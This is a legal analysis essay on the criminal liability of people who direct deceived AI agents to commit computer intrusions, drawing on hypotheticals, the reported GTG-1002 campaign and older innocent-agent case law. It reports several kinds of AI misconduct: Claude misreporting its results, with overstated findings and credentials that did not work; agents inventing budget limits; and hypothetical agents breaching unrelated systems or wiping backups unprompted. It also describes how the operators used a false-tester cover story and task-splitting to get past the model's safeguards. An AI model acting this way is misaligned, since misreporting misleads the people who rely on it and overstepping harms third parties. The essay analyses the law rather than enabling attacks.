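# Criminal intent and responsibility when people commit crimes through deceived AI models

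## The legal question and the terms needed to answer it

A person who wants a crime committed may give the work to an AI model under a false description and keep a supervisory role. That person's criminal responsibility for what the model does is a question for the general law of intent and complicity. Legislatures and courts made most of the relevant rules long before such models existed, for people who used other people to commit offences. Much of the difficulty is in working out which of those rules also apply to people who use AI models.

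Suppose a woman wants to sell a freight company's customer records. She opens an account with an AI model that can run commands over the internet, and falsely claims to work for a security firm that the company has hired to test its defences. The model scans the company's servers, finds an outdated login page, and stops for her approval. She approves, and it obtains an administrator's password. She approves again, and it finds the customer database. She then approves the transfer of the records to her own machine, having typed perhaps sixty words all evening.

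The woman is the director, the human who sets the goal and approves steps. The model is the executor, which carries out the acts. Her story about a security test is false context, meaning untrue information that makes a criminal task look lawful to whoever carries it out. Each stop is an approval point. The legal questions are whether the director is a principal (a person who commits the offence), whether anyone is an accomplice to it, and what the developer (the company that built the model or supplies access to it) owes to others when a customer uses the model this way.

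### Conduct and state of mind

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act (actus reus) and a culpable state of mind (mens rea). The actus reus includes bodily conduct and any circumstances and results that the offence requires. For a typical computer-intrusion offence, the conduct is getting into the system, the circumstance is that the owner gave no permission, and the result, if the offence requires one, is damage or loss.

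The best-known definitions of mens rea come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, adopted in 1962 and that many US states drew on when they rewrote their criminal law. The Code has four levels of mens rea (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence), and prosecutors must prove the required level separately for each material element of the offence. False context usually misleads a person about only one element. A human tester who believed the woman's story would know that he was entering a system and copying files, but he would be wrong about having permission. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the state of mind the offence requires, so he would not be guilty of any offence that requires knowing that permission was missing. The director was not mistaken about permission and so would not have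 this defence.

A person acts purposely toward conduct or a result when it is his "conscious object" to engage in that conduct or cause that result. He acts purposely toward circumstances when he is aware of them, or believes or hopes that they exist. The director wants the records, acted to get them, and knows that nobody at the freight company agreed. Even if she had told the model to take the database only when nobody was watching the logs, she would still have acted purposely, because that condition does not remove the harm that the offence exists to prevent.

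A person knowingly causes a result when he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, even if he does not want it. Suppose the model's plan, displayed at the last approval point, includes a line stating that the copying will take the company's booking system offline for some hours. If the director reads the line and approves the plan anyway, she knowingly causes the outage, although she has no interest in the booking system.

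To illustrate recklessness, suppose instead that a man with a genuine contract to test the freight company's network directs the same model, and it stops at a group of servers that may belong to the company's landlord. He realizes that his contract may not cover them, but he is behind schedule and tells it to continue. He has consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that he lacks permission. The Code also requires the disregard to be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, so the answer could depend on how unclear the ownership was and how easily he could have checked.

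If the thought never occurs to him, though it should have, he is at most negligent. The risk is the same in both versions, and only his awareness of it differs. That difference can determine whether he is guilty, because under the Code recklessness is enough when an offence definition doesn't specify a mens rea, but negligence is not. Many offences require more than either. According to Just Security, most ordinary US criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning that he was aware of the facts that made his conduct criminal, whether or not he knew it was against the law.

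Courts infer a person's state of mind from conduct and context because nobody can observe it directly. Gervais and Nay stress in *The Phantom Agent*, an article on legal intent and AI, that judges and juries do this routinely. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) considers intent relatively straightforward to prove where someone deploys a system with the explicit aim of committing a crime, and more difficult where the unlawful outcome was foreseeable but unintended. He writes about war crimes and other international offences, but the point also applies to the freight company. The director's lie is evidence against her, because a person with a real contract has no reason to invent one.

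Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, and many courts treat it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case and the leading modern US decision, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that wilful blindness can satisfy a requirement of knowledge (Rantanen, 2011). Rantanen, writing on the day of the decision, thought it might have effects well beyond patents. Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The *Model Penal Code* requires less of the prosecution, because awareness of a high probability is enough unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist. Suppose the director pays a friend to sit up overnight and click "approve". The friend strongly suspects that there is no contract, and when the director offers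 to send some paperwork, he tells her not to. He meets both the Court's test and the Code's. If he had the same suspicion but never had the chance to look, he might meet only the Code's.

### Principals, accomplices and innocent agents

A principal commits the offence, personally or through an innocent agent. An accomplice intentionally helps or encourages an offence that another person commits. US law often punishes the two alike but requires different proof of guilt for each.

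Jurisdictions differ on whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #22* (2018), a proposal for rewriting the criminal law of Washington, D.C., required purpose. Under that draft, a car salesman who knows that his customer will use the car to rob a bank is not an accomplice to the robbery unless he also wants to promote it. Washington State's statute, *Liability for conduct of another*, requires only knowledge that one's help will promote or facilitate the crime. The overnight friend, who is paid a flat fee whatever happens, could be an accomplice under Washington State's rule but not under the D.C. proposal.

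Developers are usually harder to treat as accomplices than he is. They sell the same access to everyone, and Just Security argues that the versatility of these systems and their many legitimate uses make it hard to show that a provider intended the unlawful ones. Merely supplying the model is therefore seldom a promising basis for treating a developer as an accomplice. The law of complicity offers little help in deciding whether the developer failed in some other duty.

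An accomplice's liability is derivative, meaning that it depends on an offence committed by someone else, the principal. Under the D.C. draft, prosecutors could win a conviction against an accomplice even if the principal had never been charged or had been acquitted, but they would still have to prove that the principal committed an offence.

The commission used the example of a drug dealer to show what happens when that proof is impossible. He asks his sister to collect a parcel from the post office and tells her, credibly, that it contains cooking spices, when it contains heroin. Because she does not know that she is carrying drugs, she commits no possession offence, and her brother cannot be an accomplice to an offence she did not commit. He instead counts as the principal, because his sister is an innocent agent, meaning an executor who lacks the guilt the offence requires.

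An innocent agent is usually innocent because they lack knowledge of the crime, though childhood, insanity or duress can also make an agent innocent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this idea to the reverse of the freight-company example, in which an AI agent splits a criminal plan into small jobs and hires people to do them. A hired person may be an innocent agent if they do not know that the jobs form a criminal plan, but can be guilty as a principal if they do, even though the law offers no way to convict the AI agent that gave the orders.

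### Why the model cannot be the guilty party

Current law does not treat a model as a person. The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but it does not list software. The Code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement, which a model cannot make. Gervais and Nay note that courts generally read statutory words such as "individual" and "natural person" to mean human beings, and they see no reason to change this for machines.

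Mens rea is the deeper obstacle to holding an AI criminally responsible. According to the dominant view in international law, as Coco describes it, AI lacks the conscious awareness that intent or recklessness requires. On this view, AI also cannot feel guilt or suffer punishment, and responsibility stays with the humans who develop, deploy or operate it. Even the most advanced autonomous weapon legally remains a means of warfare. A minority of scholars would one day punish AI systems themselves, but the law does not need that change to hold a human who planned the crime responsible.

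Corporations also lack minds, yet US courts have convicted them for more than a century. Courts do this by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. But a model has no employees, and no statute gives it the legal standing of a company.

Gervais and Nay also tested how far a model's behaviour resembles the conduct from which courts infer purpose. They asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, and across fifty trials they sabotaged the work with missing components, refused permissions and corrupted settings. The agent changed its methods repeatedly and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a human defendant, such persistence would help a prosecutor prove intent. One programming task is a narrow basis for any general claim, and they draw no conclusion about machine guilt from it.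 They argue that punishment presupposes something that can bear blame. They also argue that the better documented it is that these systems keep working toward a goal around obstacles, the harder it becomes for the people who deploy them to claim ignorance.

### The missing guilty principal

The director in the freight-company case cannot be convicted as an accomplice, although it is natural to say that she got somebody else to do it. Accomplice liability requires an offence by another person, and the model commits none because it cannot have the required state of mind. She can therefore be convicted only as a principal, if at all. A model also cannot be put on trial, but that alone would not protect an accomplice.

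The rule on innocent agents seems to fit this case. Hawaii enacted the *Model Penal Code* version, and the official commentary on the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another* explains that the rule combines the defendant's state of mind with the conduct he caused another to perform, though neither would be a crime alone. The director knew there was no contract, and the rule would combine that knowledge with the model's entry into the servers. However, the statute requires causing an innocent or irresponsible "person" to act, and a model may not count as one. German law has a similar phrase, and its meaning is debated more actively there.

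One way around the word is to say that the model is a tool and the director acted directly. The D.C. commission borrowed an example from the criminal-law scholar Joshua Dressler, in which a man trains his dog to fetch the neighbour's newspaper each morning and keeps the paper. The man is the thief, and nobody would call him the dog's accomplice, just as nobody would call a person who fires a gun the gun's accomplice. The dog's lack of legal personality makes the case simpler.

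Federal law in the United States avoids the difficulty. Under section 2(b) of Title 18 (*Principals*, United States Code, 2011), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be an offence had he or another performed it directly. The text does not require that whoever or whatever performs the act be a person, and the official notes refer to an "innocent agent or instrumentality". The wording fits software, although Congress was almost certainly not thinking of it when it added the provision in 1948.

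Causation could still be an obstacle to liability. Criminal law ordinarily treats a free and informed human choice as breaking the causal chain between an earlier actor and the harm, which is why someone who persuades another person to steal is an accomplice and not the thief. The D.C. commission, following the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, explained innocent agency as an exception. A deceived or coerced person has not chosen freely, so the law can regard the deceiver as the cause of what that person does. A model's choice of method is even less likely to count as a free choice, so a director cannot easily argue that the model's ingenuity broke the chain between her and the crime. She could argue instead that the harm was too remote from what she did. In the commission's illustration, a parent who leaves a loaded gun in his toddler's play area is legally responsible when the toddler shoots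 a playmate there, but not when a tornado carries the gun across the city to another child. The director asked for the entry into the freight company's servers and approved it step by step, so it is not remote.

### Crimes with AI and crimes that no human intended

The argument so far holds only if a human intended the crime. Coco separates violations committed *with* AI, where the people involved remain responsible, from violations committed *by* AI, where a system acts autonomously and unpredictably and nobody may be liable. Scholars call the extreme version a "hard AI crime", meaning conduct that would be criminal if a person did it but that no one can trace to any person's wrongful act.

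Suppose the man with the genuine contract gives the model a lawful task within clear limits, and it breaks into an unrelated company's computer to get a password that would speed up the work. He did not ask for this and saw no approval request, so he had no guilty mind to match the model's conduct, at least not at the level of purpose or knowledge. Gervais and Nay would look for recklessness in the earlier decision to release or deploy the system despite awareness of a substantial risk that it would behave like this. Negligence would suffice only for offences that accept it. In a second experiment of theirs, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and regularly invented budget limits without being told to. Such findings make it easier to show that a deployer knew of the general danger, though knowing that a model may bluff in a negotiation falls short of knowing that it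 may break into a computer.

Real cases can be both at once. If the freight company's attacker had approved the theft of customer records and the model had also wiped the backups unprompted, she would still be guilty of the theft, but the wiping would need separate analysis. Under the D.C. commission's treatment of innocent agents, a defendant who recklessly causes a child to kill is liable for his own recklessness, perhaps as manslaughter, and the child's intent to kill is not attributed to him. The same reasoning suggests that the attacker would be liable for the loss of the backups only to the extent of her own state of mind about it. She might have acted with purpose, if she had hinted that the model should wipe them, or with no state of mind that the offence recognises.

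## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

A real campaign followed much the same pattern as the freight-company example, on a far larger scale. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software on a computer. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main account of what the group did. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected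 organisations and worked with the authorities.

### How the operators divided the work

The operators built a framework that used Claude to break an attack into small technical jobs and gave the jobs to separate instances of the model. Security staff check passwords and list the services on a network every day, so each job looked legitimate to an instance that had no information about the rest. The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic, which trains Claude to avoid harmful work, describes this role-play as the key to getting past that training. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection.

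Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own, at a peak rate of several operations per second. Humans chose the targets and made the decisions at three main approval points: whether to move from studying a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials (such as passwords and digital certificates) to reach further into a network, and what data to take out and keep.

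Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the model spent two to six hours working through a database, and a human spent five to twenty minutes reading a summary and approving what to steal. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 percent. Anthropic estimates a higher share of human effort for the whole campaign, 10 to 20 percent, probably because that figure includes choosing targets and starting each operation.

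All these figures come from one company, which could observe only what passed through Claude. They would omit any hours the operators spent planning or working with other tools, so the true human share of the work may be larger. Guilt does not depend on that share, however, so the uncertainty is less important here.

### The data theft under US hacking law

The main US statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). The offence in it that best fits the database example applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". That term covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, because it includes any machine used in interstate or foreign commerce. It can also cover a machine outside the United States if its use affects American commerce.

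Access took place when the model signed in to the company's systems with credentials it had collected earlier. The legal difficulty is deciding whose access this was, and the closest appellate decision comes from a civil case. Perplexity offers an AI assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and it sued in November 2025, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed. The court considered that the user who gives the assistant a task, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes more broadly that under the CFAA a person does the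 accessing, and that the challenge is to work out which person.

The ruling helps a prosecutor, but it concerned only a preliminary injunction, and the panel noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The court left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Perplexity's assistant could not operate without direction from its user and instructions from a server, whereas Claude worked for hours between human decisions in the espionage campaign. A defence lawyer could use that difference, but would then have to explain who did access the database. The other candidates are the model, which is not a legal person, and its supplier, which had no part in choosing the target. Even if the lawyer succeeded with this argument, a prosecutor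 could rely on the federal rule that anyone who wilfully causes an act is punishable as a principal.

Lack of authorisation is easier to prove. The targeted company had given its passwords to its own staff and systems, and stealing a password does not give the thief permission to use it. A prosecutor would ask the company whether it had hired anyone to test its defences, and an answer of no would normally be sufficient proof.

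The remaining external element is obtaining information. The Senate committee responsible for the statute's 1986 revision explained that observing data is enough, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it away. In the database example, the model had extracted account details, downloaded the results and sorted them by value before a human reviewed anything. On this reading, someone had obtained the information by the time the operator read the summary, at the latest, so the final approval came after the offence was complete. The approval could still affect the penalty, because the offence becomes a felony if, among other things, the information is worth more than $5,000 or the defendant acted for private financial gain.

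### The false story as evidence of knowledge

The mental element is intent, both to gain access and to do so without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to show that a defendant knew, when he acted, why he had no permission. This is the contested point in many hacking cases, because a defendant can say he thought he had permission.

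GTG-1002's operators made that defence very hard for themselves. A person who falsely claims to be an authorised tester knows that a real tester needs permission and that he has none. The false claim therefore proves he knew the access was unauthorised, which is what made it criminal. The operators also left a record of the claim, because they had to put it in their prompts, which passed through Anthropic's systems.

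People sometimes lie to models for harmless reasons. A student practising on his own laptop might claim to be a security professional because the model refused his first request. His lie proves that he wanted to get past a refusal, but it has no bearing on whether he had permission to use the laptop. The lie in the espionage campaign is strong evidence of criminal intent because it was about permission to enter other people's computers.

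A junior operator might have a better defence. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group with more than one operator, and one of them could say his superiors had told him the same story and he believed it. If that were true, he would have the same mistake-of-fact defence as a human tester fooled by the freight-company director. Prosecutors would then have to examine what he saw and approved.

### What each approval proves

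The model wrote up the target's systems and the weakness it had found, and an operator reviewed the findings before giving the first approval. His approval is strong evidence that the access was intentional, because he knew whose computers these were and that getting in depended on a flaw.

However, this approval came after the model had sent test code to the target to check whether the weakness was real, and some of those tests may themselves have amounted to unauthorised access. For that stage, prosecutors would rely on the operator's original instruction, which named the target and started the work.

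Approving the use of stolen credentials is ambiguous evidence of criminal intent, because authorised testers also collect passwords and try them, as real attackers do. An operator who approves this step knows that the model can enter the next system only by presenting someone else's identity, but a junior operator who believed the contract was real could know that too. The approvals also did not cover every entry. Anthropic reports that humans reviewed the collected credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, while the model worked out for itself which credentials opened which of the others. An operator can still intend those entries without having approved each one, just as a man who tells a burglar to try every door in a corridor intends the entry through whichever door opens.

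The decision about what data to take and keep is the hardest to reconcile with the cover story. A tester may copy a small sample to prove that it could be stolen, but he has no reason to sort a client's data by intelligence value or decide how much to keep. An operator who read a summary organised that way and then chose what to take could hardly claim he believed he was protecting the company.

The model took some actions between human approvals. In the database example, it created a hidden user account that would allow later access, and it did this before the human review. Anthropic does not report whether anyone had asked for the account. As with the wiped backups in the freight-company case, a director's liability for it would depend on their own state of mind. The operators appear to have handed their access to other teams after collecting their intelligence, which is some evidence that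 they wanted it to last.

### Why the share of labour does not decide who is the principal

The hacking statute requires no minimum effort. Its elements are access, lack of authorisation, intent and information, and a person can satisfy all of them with one command. Someone who spent ten minutes reading and then clicked once can therefore be treated as the principal, even if the model worked for four hours.

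The division of labour does not settle guilt among humans either. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Nosal, a former executive of a recruitment firm. His associates had used a current employee's password to get into the firm's database after the firm had withdrawn their own access. Nosal did not log in himself, but he was guilty as an accomplice because his associates committed the offence. He would have been no more guilty if he had typed half of the searches. If a model had done the searching in their place, a court could have convicted him only as a principal, whatever share of the work the model had done.

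The division of labour could still matter at sentencing. The federal Sentencing Guidelines recommend a longer sentence for someone who organises or leads criminal activity with five or more participants. They define a participant as a person who is criminally responsible, so instances of Claude would not count, however many were used. But the same increase applies if the activity is "otherwise extensive", and the official commentary allows a court to consider the unknowing services of outsiders when deciding whether it is. Whether model instances can count as outsiders seems to be an open question.

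### Attempt, and the credentials that did not work

The campaign probably stole no data from most of its roughly 30 targets. Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only a handful of them. Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its results. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

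The hacking statute punishes an attempt under the same penalty provisions as the completed offence. In federal law, an attempt generally requires an intent to commit the offence and a substantial step towards committing it. Suppose the model invents an administrator's password for a chemical company and reports it as real, and an operator approves its use. Nobody gains access with the password, but the operator has still tried to, and he failed only because he was wrong about a fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a court judges an attempt by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be, so he has no defence on the ground that the password was invented.

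Similarly, if the model copied a document from a public web page and described it as confidential, there was no unauthorised access and so no completed offence involving that document. An operator who believed the model had broken in to get it could still be guilty of an attempt.

It is harder to say when an attempt begins. At some targets the model may have scanned the network and found nothing useful, so that no operator ever reached the first approval point. Under the *Model Penal Code*, scouting the place where the crime is to happen, or soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of it, can be a substantial step if it strongly corroborates a criminal purpose. Both come close to what the operators did when they gave the model a target and set it to work, although the model may not qualify as an agent. The Code also has a defence for a person who voluntarily and completely gives up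 the plan. An operator who stopped because the model had found no way in would not qualify, since he did not have a change of heart.

The false reports also make prosecution harder. Claude kept detailed records of the systems it found, the credentials it collected and the data it took. These records are good evidence of what the operators read and believed, but much weaker evidence that an intrusion took place, because the model sometimes recorded successes that had not happened. To prove a completed offence, prosecutors would need the victim's own logs.

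### Conspiracy among the operators

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit an offence, and the hacking statute punishes both conspiracy and attempt. The general federal conspiracy statute also requires that one of the conspirators act to advance the plan. There is plenty of evidence of agreement in GTG-1002, since the operators shared a framework and the model's records allowed one operator to take over from another. The other teams that apparently received the access would be conspirators if they had agreed to the plan.

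A conspiracy charge would help if prosecutors could prove that four people ran the campaign but not which of them approved the attack on a particular bank. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), each conspirator is also liable for reasonably foreseeable offences that the others commit to further the plan. Some states do not follow this rule, and the *Model Penal Code* rejects it.

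The model cannot be a conspirator. Federal courts require at least two people who genuinely agree, so a defendant whose only agreement is with an undercover officer is not guilty of conspiracy. Some states follow the *Model Penal Code* and convict a person who believes he has an agreement even if the other party is pretending, but the Code still refers to an agreement with another person. A director who works alone with a model would therefore have to be charged with the completed offence or an attempt.

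### Charges and the problem of state sponsorship

Anthropic names no individual and mentions no arrest, and nobody seems to have been publicly charged over the campaign. One reason may be that attributing an attack to a group doesn't identify a defendant. Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, describes it more cautiously as "likely China nexus". Anthropic itself later wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Any of these descriptions may be good enough for a company deciding how to defend its network, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a named person gave the instructions.

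State sponsorship is no defence to the charge. The hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work by US agencies but has no equivalent exemption for foreign ones. Sponsorship could support a further charge, because US law also punishes stealing trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government. Prosecution is difficult because the sponsoring state usually controls the suspects and the evidence. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law bars the extradition of Chinese citizens. A US grand jury indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies in 2014, and a decade later prosecutors had not brought any of them to trial.

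Such cases occasionally end in a sentence. *Syrian hacker who served Assad regime gets 42 months in US prison* (Otto, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a US court sentenced Ahmad Umar Agha, who had carried out cyberattacks in support of Syria's Assad government, to 42 months in prison. His best-known act was posting a false Associated Press tweet in 2013 about a bombing at the White House. He was sentenced 13 years later, after the Assad government had fallen.

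### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during such access to further another crime. This enforcement is to take place under the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and all other applicable federal criminal laws. One of the order's examples is "employing AI agents" to gain unlawful access to data that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

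The order doesn't create an offence or change the elements of an existing one, which only Congress could do, so prosecutors must still prove intent and lack of authorisation. Its example about AI agents is narrower than the hacking statute, under which a person can be guilty even if nobody uses the data. The order's wording matches the view that the human is the principal, since a person "employs" an agent and the order directs enforcement at that person. Johnson similarly concludes that under existing law, people who intend to profit from a scheme could face charges when software acts on their behalf.

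### Later cases with less supervision

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found GTG-1002's method in use among every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals. It noted that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the group's framework. People still set the targets and reviewed what data to take.

One Russian espionage operation automated even more of the routine work. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The human operator mostly stepped in to adjust the instructions. The operator may not have separately approved any particular rebuild, so prosecutors would have to prove intent from the design of the system. That evidence could be strong, because a person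 who sets up a process to defeat security products has decided in advance what he wants to happen each time.

Anthropic also describes operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 through legitimate "bug bounty" schemes, in which companies reward people who report security flaws, from two companies that he had also infiltrated and extorted. Bounty schemes invite strangers to test a company's systems, which could complicate the question of authorisation, but the invitation has conditions and does not cover extortion. The attacker's extortion demands would be good evidence that he knew he was acting outside the schemes.

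Less skilled people have also used the method. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported in June that a novice had breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, leaving the routine work to the agents.

The largest such case became public in October. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker direct AI agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours and cost about $50 in model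 use. The hacker ran the agents on Cairn, a free AI problem-solving platform that at least three attackers have abused, according to Arghire's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026).

This operator may have approved nothing after the first instruction, so prosecutors might lack the step-by-step evidence available against GTG-1002. They could still prove intent fairly easily, because the instruction described the hacker's preferred ways of breaking in. It might be harder to prove that the hacker obtained information, because Reuters could not establish how much data left the victims' systems, and Deere saw no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Prosecutors could charge attempt for any victim where they could not prove this element, and for the more than 1,000 sites the agents failed to enter. They could not charge conspiracy if the hacker really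 worked alone. The Reuters story mentions no arrest.

There seem to be no reported convictions so far of people who directed an AI agent through an intrusion, although Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Breaking those rules is not necessarily a crime, and a ban requires far less proof than a conviction. Ordinary hacking prosecutions continue. In September 2026 a US court sentenced Cameron John Wagenius, a former soldier, to 70 months in prison for conspiring to hack telecommunications companies and extort them, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). The announcement's summary of his crimes does not mention an AI agent. The first defendant in a case involving an AI agent is more likely to be a careless criminal than a state operator. One French-speaking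 ShinyHunters suspect, for example, exposed the address of his own server and several access codes for his messaging accounts.

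## Crimes carried out by people who did not know: the court decisions

The first court to try someone for directing an AI agent through an intrusion will have to reason from the many decisions about humans who carried out crimes for someone else. Since the sixteenth century, English courts have dealt with defendants who got an unsuspecting person to carry out a crime, and courts in Australia and the United States have built on those decisions.

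Without the rule on innocent agents, a man who used an unsuspecting servant to deliver poison to his enemy would have gone free. According to a seventeenth-century law report, the rule was needed because otherwise "a man should be murdered and there should be no principal". The quotation appears in the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), a drugs case in which several judges reviewed the history of the rule.

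Two of those judges, Justices McHugh and Gummow, relied on a definition that the Law Commission for England and Wales wrote in 1972. Under that definition, the person who carries out the act may perform all or only some of the external elements of the offence, and he may be guilty of another offence as long as he is innocent of "the offence charged". For example, if a man kills a colleague by slipping cyanide into her coffee, believing it is a laxative, he has committed an offence but not murder, and the woman who put the cyanide in the bottle can be guilty of murder through him.

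### Poison that took an unplanned route

In *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son George, who was in the care of a nurse, Sarah Stephens. Michael gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her it was medicine and the baby should have a teaspoonful every night. These details come from a student summary, LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, which describes Michael's case despite its title. Stephens thought the baby did not need medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Stephens's five-year-old son later found it and gave some to the baby, who died.

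Michael's defence was that the other child had caused the death. The court rejected this and, according to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, treated the case as though she had administered the poison herself. This goes further than the basic rule, because the person Michael deceived did not do what she asked. Stephens, the nurse, decided not to give the baby what was in the bottle and unknowingly came close to defeating the plan. The baby died because a child too young to be responsible happened to give it the poison. But Michael had intended the baby to die by this poison, and nobody who handled the bottle after her knew what was in it.

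A director may therefore still be responsible when the executor refuses. Suppose a man gives a model a program that deletes a competitor's records, but tells the model it is a clean-up tool. The model declines to run it and leaves it in a shared folder, where an automatic process runs every new program at midnight. On the reasoning in *Michael*, the deletion is still his act. A modern court would also ask whether the result was too remote from what he did, and he would have a better argument that it was if the program had sat in the folder for a year.

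In the much older case of Saunders and Archer, which sources date variously between 1573 and 1576, both the victim and the route were unplanned. John Saunders wanted to be rid of his wife. Alexander Archer advised him to use poison and supplied it. Saunders hid it in a roasted apple and gave it to his wife, who ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders objected mildly, but he watched the girl eat it because he did not want to give himself away. She died. According to a digest of *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, the court held Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter even though he had not meant her to have the apple. His wife, who did not know about the poison, was innocent.

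The judges thought that Archer, by contrast, was not an accessory to the girl's murder, because he had agreed only to the death of the wife. They were uneasy about releasing him, and he stayed in prison until he obtained a pardon. Later writers have usually explained the result by Saunders's presence in the room. He saw the girl get the apple and kept quiet, which amounted to accepting a new victim, and Archer had never advised that. If Saunders had been out of the house, the girl's death would have been an accident in carrying out Archer's plan, and Archer might well have been guilty.

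An approval point could make the same difference to someone who helps a director. Suppose a man sells the freight-company director a method for breaking into that company's servers. At an approval point, she sees that the model has reached another firm's servers and tells it to continue. She is then in Saunders's position, and the seller is in Archer's. If the model had made the same mistake without stopping for approval, nobody would have made a new decision about the victim, and the seller would find it harder to deny responsibility for the result.

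### Guilt through a man whose conviction the court quashed

In *R v Cogan and Leak* (decided 1975, reported 1976), the English Court of Appeal considered whether a defendant can be guilty when the man he used has a complete defence. After the two men came home from drinking, Leak arranged for Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who had not consented and, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, sobbed throughout. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. The jury accepted Cogan's claim that he had believed she consented, but found that he had no reasonable grounds for that belief.

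Weeks before the appeal, the House of Lords had held in *R v Morgan* that an honest belief in consent was a defence to rape even if it was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction, but it upheld Leak's. According to a digest of *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the court said that Leak had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose" and that Cogan's intention was irrelevant to Leak's guilt. Leak knew that his wife had not consented. The House of Lords dismissed his petition for a further appeal, as ICLR's *R v Cogan* records.

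The result is easy to accept, but its legal basis is less clear. Leak was charged with aiding and abetting, which normally requires an offence by someone else, and Cogan had committed none. The court reasoned that the external elements of rape had still taken place and that Leak had brought them about with a guilty mind. It added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as a principal acting through Cogan. That raised another problem, because English law at the time did not allow a husband to be convicted of raping his wife while they lived together. The court held that this rule did not protect a husband who used another man to carry out the act.

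Neither difficulty would arise on the same facts in England today. The House of Lords abolished the husband's exemption in 1991, and since 2003 a defendant's belief in consent has had to be reasonable. A court would probably convict Cogan of rape and Leak as his accomplice. The reasoning still matters for other offences in which the person who carries out the act is honestly mistaken.

### The Model Penal Code and the federal statute

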